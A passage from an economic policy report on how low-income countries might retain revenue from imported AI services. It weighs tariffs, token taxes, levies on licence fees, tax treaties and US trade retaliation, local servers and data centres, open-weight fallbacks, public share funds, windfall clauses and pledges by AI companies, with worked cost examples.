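Some of the disagreement comes from how the two sides present their numbers. If governments in developing countries collect around $8 trillion a year, Banga's $10 billion is also about 0.1% of their revenue. The deeper disagreement is over whether those governments could have collected the money. Tariffs are often far below the permitted maximum, and someone who streams a thousand songs would not have bought them all on imported CDs, so Banga's figure is better read as an upper limit.

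Neither estimate includes AI services, which were never imported as physical goods. Under the middle estimate of AI payments, a 10% duty on them in every low-income economy would raise a total of $11 million a year.

Supporters of duties also hope to protect local companies while they grow, but a duty on AI could easily hurt those companies instead. The Ugandan company that sells an assistant in Luganda charges $100 and spends $40 of it on foreign tokens and cloud computing. If Uganda charges a 10% duty on all foreign AI, the company's costs rise by $4 while a foreign assistant sold at $100 becomes $10 more expensive, so the company gains a $6 advantage. But a duty is easier to collect from a registered company than from households paying by card. If customs officers collect it only from companies, the local firm pays the $4 while households that subscribe to its foreign rival pay no duty.

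Members of the African Continental Free Trade Area agreed in its digital protocol not to charge duties on one another's digital products. A member government that taxed American AI would also have to decide whether an assistant built in Nairobi on an American model counted as Kenyan.

### Taxing tokens

In 2026 several Americans proposed taxing AI use directly. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge for each token, and Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for tokens. They mainly wanted to replace the tax revenue that governments lose when AI does the work of employees, not to help countries that import AI.

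Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that a token tax could help low-income countries too. The tax would be a percentage added to the customer's bill, such as 10 cents on $1 of tokens at a 10% rate. The country where the customer lives would collect it, wherever the computers are. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens that developers report. The tax would apply only to final customers, because taxing businesses that use AI to make something else would raise costs at each later stage of production.

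A token tax is very close to VAT. In the imaginary economy, a 10% rate would raise $5 million a year from households, on top of the VAT they already pay. OpenAI's customers would probably bear all of the token tax at first.

A fixed charge per token works much worse. The commentator Dave Friedman, whose objections *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* summarises, argues that a token is only an accounting unit and that developers could reduce the count by splitting text differently. A fixed charge also takes a larger share of the bill as token prices fall. Suppose the charge is 20 cents per million tokens. When the Kampala firm used 50 million tokens at $2 per million, it would have paid $10 on a $100 bill. After it switched to an agent that uses 500 million tokens at $0.40 per million, it would pay $100 on a $200 bill. Users would also pay more tax in languages that models split into more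 tokens. If a reply in Luganda takes twice as many tokens as the same reply in English, the tax on it is twice as high.

Any tax on AI also needs a definition of AI. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that this is difficult because AI is built into so many other services. The Lilongwe bank that buys office software with an AI assistant pays one price for both. If governments taxed only separately billed AI, software companies would stop billing it separately. A token tax also misses open-weight models that firms run on their own machines, since nobody sells them the tokens. Irwin and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

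Friedman's other objection is that taxing American developers would make foreign ones relatively cheaper. This matters for the United States but not for Uganda, which can tax every company that sells to Ugandans at the same rate. Poor countries have more reason to worry about the American proposals themselves. If the United States put a 10% surcharge on all tokens its companies sell, including those sold abroad, and the companies passed it on, low-income economies could pay up to $11 million more a year, and the U.S. government would collect the money.

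### A levy that reaches the rent

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* makes the strongest case that taxes can keep money in the country. Its model economy is based on Britain and uses robots as well as AI. Robots are ordinary machines, so competition holds down what their owners earn. The AI's foreign owners collect their rent as a licence fee. Local firms deduct this fee from their taxable profits, so corporate tax collects very little of it.

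| Policy | Tax revenue as a share of output | Foreigners' share of the country's capital in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on the licence fee, paid out to citizens | 4.0% | 40% |

The robot tax raises money, but the full licence fee, 13% of output, still goes abroad. The levy and the withholding tax both apply to the fee, and they slow the rate at which foreign owners use their rent to buy up the country's capital. The paper concludes that taxes on tokens would mostly fail to tax the rent, which seems to contradict Irwin and colleagues. But that conclusion is about a charge on the number of tokens or on computing power, and a tax set as a percentage of the customer's bill is much closer to the levy that works in the paper's model.

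The case for the levy depends heavily on how the foreign owner responds. In the basic version of the model, the owner doesn't raise its price or offer less AI when the tax arrives, so the foreign company bears the tax by assumption. In another version, owners supply less AI as their after-tax return falls. The country's output is then about a fifth lower than without the tax, a far larger loss than the revenue gained, though the size of that loss is only illustrative.

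The model's AI sector is also very large, since a 10% levy can raise 3.7% of output only if AI revenue equals 37% of output. In low-income economies, AI payments are about 0.02% of GDP, so the same levy would raise about 0.002% of GDP. The paper acknowledges that the 30% withholding rate is higher than most tax treaties allow.

### Tax talks and trade threats

Tax treaties limit what many countries can charge foreign companies, and Jose describes two attempts to change the rules as stalled. One of them, a plan negotiated by the OECD and the G20, would have given countries a share of the profits that the largest companies earn from their residents. It would have applied only to companies with profits above 10% of revenue, so it would raise nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic at present.

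Developing countries, led by African governments, moved the discussion to the United Nations. Negotiators there are drafting a convention on international tax cooperation, with a separate protocol on taxing cross-border services such as software and online advertising. The United States walked out in February 2025, but the talks continued without it through 2026. The texts are due to reach the General Assembly in 2027.

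The protocol could help a country whose treaties now prevent it from taxing foreign services. It would make less difference to how Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria tax American AI companies, because these countries have no income tax treaties with the United States. They can already tax the companies under their own laws, unless the companies sell through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the taxing country.

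American trade policy is a greater obstacle. The United States has threatened and used trade measures against digital services taxes under Section 301 of its Trade Act, which allows it to retaliate against policies it considers unfair. Canada cancelled its digital services tax in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. An analysis of American trade deals with nine partners, cited by Jose, found that the United States had obtained promises on digital taxes, data and duties by threatening higher tariffs on other goods. Cambodia agreed in October 2025 not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies.

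VAT is the safest choice because it applies to local and foreign sellers alike. A tax aimed only at foreign companies is riskier for a country that exports goods to the United States, which may retaliate with tariffs. Suppose the imaginary economy sells Americans $500 million of clothes a year. If the United States responded to a 3% digital tax with an extra 10% tariff, and exporters had to absorb half of it, they would lose $25 million a year. The tax would raise $3 million if the country paid $100 million for AI, and $120,000 at today's level of spending.

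## Would running or owning part of the AI supply keep more money at home?

A tax keeps part of each AI payment at home, but the rest still goes abroad. A country could instead run some of the AI itself or own part of the companies that supply it. Running AI at home keeps a larger share of each payment in the country, but the fixed costs are high and low-income economies have few AI users to cover them.

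### From foreign access to a national model

Quach and Huang rank the options so that each costs more and gives users more control than the one before. A customer who buys access to a foreign developer's model controls little beyond what she asks it. A firm that runs an open-weight model on a foreign cloud also controls the version, so the developer can't change or retire the model the firm relies on. Running that model on computers in its own country lets the firm keep its data there too. Training a national model adds control over what the model learns from and what it refuses to do, but the chips come from abroad under every option.

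Quach and Huang describe the costs only in words, so the table uses assumed prices.

| | Stays, of every $100 spent | Fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign developer's model | $3–5 by card, $13 through a reseller | None |
| Open-weight model on a foreign cloud | About $28 | A technician's time |
| Open-weight model on a server at home | About $35 | $300,000 for the server, plus staff |
| National model | About $35 | $8–14 million per training run, plus servers |

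The last row assumes that a third of the training budget pays local engineers and the rest buys imported computing, so a national model keeps no more money at home than a server does. The row takes its training cost from *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, which estimates $8–14 million on newer chips and $19–32 million on older ones. The average low-income economy pays about $4.5 million a year for AI, so one training run on newer chips would cost as much as two or three years of its payments. The model would also become outdated quickly, since leading developers spend far more on training each year.

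### When does a server pay for itself?

The Kampala delivery firm's agent uses 500 million tokens a month, which cost $200 at $0.40 per million. Suppose that price is for a mid-sized open-weight model, and that one Nvidia H100 chip can process 4,000 tokens a second, counting both input and output.

The firm could instead rent a chip from E2E Networks in Delhi for about $2.90 an hour and run the model itself. Ten hours a day for 26 days would cost $754 a month, and a Ugandan technician might charge $250 to look after it one day a week. The total of about $1,000 is five times the firm's current bill. To match the price of buying access, five such firms would have to share the chip and keep it busy two thirds of the time. The technician's fee and about $30 in card charges would stay in Uganda.

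A server in Kampala needs far more customers. The table shows the assumed yearly cost of one with eight chips.

| | Cost per year | Stays in Uganda |
|---|---|---|
| Server, $300,000 spread over four years | $75,000 | $0 |
| Interest at 10%, paid to a foreign lender | $15,000 | $0 |
| Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Two technicians | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Room, backup power, internet and repairs | $10,000 | $10,000 |
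| Total | $139,000 | $49,000 |

For $139,000 a year, customers could buy as many tokens as 58 such firms use, which is 34% of what the server could process running day and night. But customers send most of their messages during working hours, when the server would have to be busy 97% of the time, causing long queues. In practice, the server breaks even only if it also has work at night, such as translating schoolbooks.

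The owner pays $90,000 a year abroad however little the server is used, so with fewer than 39 firms as customers, the server sends more dollars abroad than buying access would. With 39 to 58 firms, it sends fewer dollars abroad but costs more in total than access. A country that rations dollars might accept the extra cost.

Falling prices make the investment riskier. If token prices keep falling by 55% a year, the server has to run at 77% of its round-the-clock capacity to break even in its second year, and it can't break even in its third year even at full capacity. The owner can offset part of the price decline by downloading newer models that do the same work with less computing.

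The largest open-weight models need more than one server. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, while a server with eight H100 chips has 0.64 terabytes of memory. The owner would need three servers, costing $900,000 in total, just to load it.

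Buying a server makes the most sense for an organisation that has steady work or must keep its data in the country, such as a tax authority or a national hospital.

### Can cheap electricity make up the difference?

Some low-income economies, such as Ethiopia, have cheap hydropower and could in principle sell computing to the rest of the world. Lokshin's World Bank paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) tests this idea with a trade model of 85 countries, in which buyers choose suppliers by delivered price. Distance adds a cost for inference, because users wait for each answer, but not for training, where a short delay doesn't matter. Buyers also add a "sovereignty premium" when they distrust a supplier's country.

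Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers of computing, yet they export almost none of it to rich countries. Production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries, because hardware makes up most of the cost and its price is about the same everywhere. Suppose an Ethiopian company offers an hour of computing for $1.80 and an American one charges $2.10. If a German bank adds 20% to the Ethiopian price because it worries about data protection or a sudden change in the law, it compares $2.16 with $2.10 and buys from the American company.

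Cheap power is a small advantage, as the Kampala server shows. Free electricity would save its owner $9,000 a year, or 6.5% of the total cost. Each percentage point of interest costs $1,500, so an interest rate six points higher would cancel the saving. Most borrowers in poor countries pay over six points more than Amazon or Google.

Some of the model's inputs are judgements. Each country's grid reliability score, for example, partly reflects Lokshin's own assessment, according to his *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026). The result also concerns exports rather than domestic use. A Ugandan hospital doesn't distrust a Ugandan server because of its location, though the server's owner still pays the higher interest rate.

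*Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) argues on engineering grounds for building data centres where energy is plentiful and sending the work there by fibre-optic cable. Sending a gigabyte takes about 0.06 kilowatt-hours. The Kampala firm's 500 million tokens come to roughly two gigabytes of text, so moving them would use about 0.12 kilowatt-hours, compared with about 45 for processing them. The paper also notes that Northern Virginia hosts roughly 13% of the world's data-centre capacity. If crowded places like that can't get more power, buyers may care less about price and trust than about who can supply computing soon. That would help countries with spare power, but few low-income economies have much of it.

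### What a foreign data centre leaves behind

Low-income economies have less than 0.1% of the world's capacity in data centres that rent out space, according to the World Bank. Governments that want more capacity often try to attract foreign companies, expecting local computers to bring local income. How much income they bring depends mainly on tax.

Suppose a foreign company builds a 10-megawatt data centre, which can power about 7,700 H100 chips with their servers and cooling. The company rents out each chip for 70% of the hours in a year at $2.90 an hour, earning $137 million a year in total. The building costs $100 million and lasts 20 years, and the company employs 50 local people. The other prices are the same as for the Kampala server.

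| Where the $137 million goes | Per year | Stays in the host country |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers, with interest | $87 million | $0 |
| Building, with interest | $10 million | $1.7 million |
| Electricity | $6 million | $6 million |
| Staff, land and local services | $2.8 million | $2.8 million |
| Income tax at 30% | $9.5 million | $9.5 million |
| Profit after tax | $22 million | $0 |

The host country keeps about $20 million, or 15% of the revenue, and nearly half of that is income tax. If the government waives the tax, the country keeps about $10.5 million, or 8%. Both figures overstate the gain because they don't subtract the cost of producing the electricity. If the country is short of power, the data centre may take it from factories that would have employed more people.

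Some governments are nonetheless giving up this tax revenue. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, reports that India has exempted foreign cloud companies and data-centre operators from tax until 2047. Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and cheap electricity. The chapter warns of a race to the bottom in which countries outbid one another for the same investment.

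A tax holiday can still be worthwhile for the country that wins. In the example, the country gets $10.5 million with the holiday and $20 million if the company comes without it, so the holiday is worthwhile if the chance that the company would have come anyway is below about half. The holiday also costs less than it appears if the company would have moved its profits abroad, for instance by overpaying its parent for software. A government that has to offer something could ask for a stake in return. A tenth of the after-tax profit would be worth about $2 million a year, or $3 million if the company paid no tax.

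The World Bank adds that a company's bargaining position weakens once it has built something it can't move, because the government can then raise taxes or the price of land. Companies know this and demand better terms at the start. The argument fits mines better than data centres, because chips are a data centre's largest cost and last only a few years, so an owner who dislikes the government's new terms can decline to replace them.

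### The case for control

Countries may want their own computing to secure their access to AI, as well as to keep income at home. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

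The United States lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country that produces AI models can cut off other countries' access within days, even if they are allies. They worry mostly about cyber defence, since a country that can't use the best models may be slower to find weaknesses in its power grid or banks. They think the danger will grow as models improve, but they don't recommend that most countries try to train leading models. Two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for such models.

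*AI's Political Impact* is more sceptical and calls the pursuit of "AI sovereignty" a possible development trap. One reason is that it often fails to make a country independent. A country with its own data centre still depends on foreign chips and software, and the home country of a cloud company may claim legal power over data stored elsewhere. Another reason is that data centres can provoke political opposition. Residents of Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data-centre boom, are protesting against the pace of building. A private developer can respond by moving to another country, but a government that has promised a national data centre can't. The last reason is that AI is cheaper at scale. If each of the 25 low-income economies trained its own $10 million model, together they would spend $250 million, more than twice what they now pay for AI in a year, and end up with 25 weak models.

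For ordinary users, comparing the cost of a server with the losses it would prevent supports the World Bank's view. Suppose a three-week cut-off every two years removed every model the Kampala firm could use. The firm gains $200 a month from AI, so it would lose $140 each time, or $70 a year. The 58 firms that could support a server would together lose about $4,000 a year, or 3% of what the server costs. The June order was milder than this, because other developers' models stayed available. The losses would be larger for a hospital or payment system that can't stop for three weeks, or for a firm that has dismissed the people who used to do the work.

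Some products that companies sell as "sovereign" give the buyer little control. Stanford HAI's *Sovereignty for Sale* describes how American technology companies have adapted their services for governments that want independence from foreign technology. Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals* describes several kinds of deal, including OpenAI's offer to governments of infrastructure for running AI in their own countries. If OpenAI owns the equipment or supplies the model, the host country keeps roughly as much money as it would from any other foreign data centre, and the American government could still stop the service.

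### Cheaper ways to reduce the risk

Woodward and Rogoyski favour open-weight models as a fallback, as does the World Bank. Storing a copy costs very little, since even Kimi K3 fits on an ordinary hard disk. To use it in an emergency, a country also needs chips it can rent at short notice, preferably from companies in more than one country, and people who have practised the switch. Quach and Huang call this a "controllable productivity floor" and recommend regular tests. The fallback would be weaker than the best closed models, and it carries a political risk because Chinese companies now make the leading open-weight models. The World Bank notes that dependence on a trading partner can influence a country's choice of technology even without any threat.

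Small models can run without an internet connection. A model with four billion parameters takes up about two gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, so it fits on a laptop or a good phone. A clinic that already owns the laptop pays nobody for inference. It can also copy the model from a memory card, which matters where mobile data is expensive. A small model can draft a letter or summarise a guideline, but it stores less knowledge than a large one and will probably do worse in Luganda or Chichewa, so it suits routine work that someone can check.

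Contracts that make switching easy also limit prices. In the earlier example, a rival's offer of $105 capped what a supplier could charge. If $20 of that was the cost of switching, a contract that removed this cost would lower the cap to $85. Quach and Huang suggest that governments require such terms in their own purchases, including the right to take their data and test results to another supplier and notice before a supplier replaces a model. Brookings (2026) recommends similar terms, along with using different suppliers for different parts of the system, and calls this approach "managed interdependence".

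Governments can also buy together, as Quach and Huang suggest for public institutions and researchers. If low-income economies pooled half of their $110 million and got a 20% discount, they would save $11 million a year. These economies account for less than 0.1% of world spending on AI, so they have little power to demand a discount. But a developer could afford to give one, since extra users cost it only the computing they use, especially if the buyers would otherwise use a free or open-weight model.

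Pooling helps more with fixed costs. Several universities could share a server that one of them could not keep busy alone. Countries that share a language could also adapt one open-weight model together. Quach and Huang point to SEA-LION, a family of open-weight models for Southeast Asian languages developed by a Singaporean programme. Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda and others could share the cost of a similar model for Swahili.

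### Buying shares in AI companies

A country could let its AI payments go abroad and try to recover some of the money by owning shares in AI and chip companies. Suppose the imaginary economy, with its GDP of $20 billion, sets up a public fund that buys these shares and spends 4% of their value each year. The fund would need about $80 million, or 0.4% of GDP, to replace the $3 million a year that leaves at today's level of payments, and $2 billion, or 10% of GDP, to replace the $80 million a year that leaves in the worked case.

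If a government borrowed the $2 billion for the fund at the 8.2% that the poorest countries pay private lenders, it would owe $164 million a year in interest, twice what the fund would pay out. Kenya's treasury earned dividends from M-Pesa because it already owned 35% of Safaricom, which grew out of the state phone company. Malawi's government has no such stake in OpenAI and would have to buy one at the market price.

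The best argument for a fund is that it works as insurance. The shares it held would rise in value if AI companies came to earn very large rents from poor countries, which is when those countries would most need the money. Low-income economies produce 0.5% of world output. If AI and chip companies were together worth $10 trillion, owning the same share of them would take $50 billion, about 8% of these economies' combined GDP. They might also buy the wrong companies, if the rent moves from developers to chip makers.

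Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, argues that poor countries should spend scarce money on helping their own firms acquire robots and other machines that use AI, rather than on a share fund. Local wages would rise and local managers would learn to use the machines, which wouldn't happen with shares in an American company. But a robot in Lilongwe that replaces a worker who earns $2,000 a year loses money at today's prices, whereas a share earns the same return wherever its owner lives. Proenca also assumes that AI will transform rich economies. If it doesn't, roads and power lines are probably a better investment than robots or shares.

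### Promises to share the profits

Under a *windfall clause*, an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, proposed the idea and described such profits as unlikely but not implausible. Making the promise costs a company little, because it will probably never have to pay.

For the same reason, the clause would do nothing about today's payments. Suppose Anthropic promised a fifth of any annual profit above 1% of world output (about $1.25 trillion). It made a loss in the third quarter of 2026, so it would owe nothing. If it made a profit of $2 trillion in a year, it would owe $150 billion. Low-income economies have about 8% of the world's people, so equal payments to everyone in the world would give them about $12 billion, or 2% of their GDP.

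*Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, goes much further. They recommend it as a way for governments to handle very powerful AI, but don't expect it to happen. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to develop such AI slowly and under joint inspection. The US government also pays each citizen a dividend, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the scenario. The dividend starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, when AI is doing most office work and the economy is growing extremely fast.

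Under the plan described by Astral Codex Ten, other countries agree to follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates. The account doesn't give the size of that share. If each person received only 1% of the first American dividend, that would be $250 a year, or 40% of output per person in Madagascar. But the account calls the sharing "a nice gesture" that the plan doesn't strictly need, because no other country could do much with AI by itself, so poor countries would depend on goodwill.

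History gives little reason to expect rich countries to share AI wealth with poor ones. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* notes that rich countries have rarely made large, lasting transfers to poor ones. Malagasy citizens, unlike American voters, can't use American elections to demand a share of AI wealth. Katya Klinova, who leads work on AI for development at a United Nations innovation lab, similarly argues that every kind of redistribution relies on powerful people continuing to share, even if they no longer need the recipients' labour.

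Rich countries might share the benefits of AI out of self-interest, to gain allies, as well as to help growth and give poorer countries more control over their technology, according to Dennis and Manning in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, which considers why the US government might share, identifies credibility as a key problem, because one administration can promise a yearly payment and the next can cancel it. A recipient government would do better to get assets at the start, such as shares held in its own name, because a donor can't take those back as easily as it can stop a yearly payment.

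### Who has promised what?

The commitments so far are mostly free credits, training and the companies' own investment. None of the commitments in the table gives the government of a low-income country shares or a claim on profits.

| Who | What | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies working with the US State Department | More than $100 million, including $10 million in Amazon cloud credits and $1 million in access to Claude | Committed before 2025 |
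| Microsoft | $50 billion to narrow the AI gap between rich and developing countries | Pledged in February 2026 |
| AI companies at the India AI Impact Summit | Anonymised data on how people use AI, and better testing in more languages | Pledged in February 2026, with no money attached |
| United Nations | A $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable computing | A target |
| AI companies, under a windfall clause | A share of extremely large profits | A proposal |
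| United States and China, under *Plan A* | A share of AI wealth for other countries | A proposal |

The State Department programme began when Antony Blinken was secretary of state, and Tech.co's *Tech Giants Join US Government to Close AI Access Gap* lists the contributions. Anthropic's $1 million would cover a $200 monthly bill like the Kampala firm's for about 400 firms for one year. The firms would then have to pay for themselves, after building their work around Claude. Credits therefore reduce the outflow for a while and may increase it later.

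Microsoft's $50 billion pledge, reported by Chowdhry (2026) in *Microsoft And Responsible AI Leaders Pledge $50 Billion*, is about 450 times what low-income economies pay for AI in a year. But if Microsoft spends most of it on data centres that it will own, it will expect a return, and the host countries will keep about as much as in the 10-megawatt example. The promises made at the summit in India, which ThePrint describes, could at least help governments measure how much AI their residents use.

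António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set the $3 billion target at the same summit, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits all* (2026). A fund of that size could pay all the low-income economies' current AI bills for 27 years. It would probably do more good by paying for things those bills don't cover, such as tools for local languages and farming. Klinova argues that companies neglect such tools because customers have little money, and that general access to models designed for rich countries won't replace them.

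The largest subsidy may be free access to ChatGPT, which was never announced as a commitment. If ChatGPT has 1.9 million free users in low-income economies and each costs OpenAI $1 a month, the company spends about $23 million a year on them. That is almost as much as the $24 million its subscribers there would pay by the earlier rough count.
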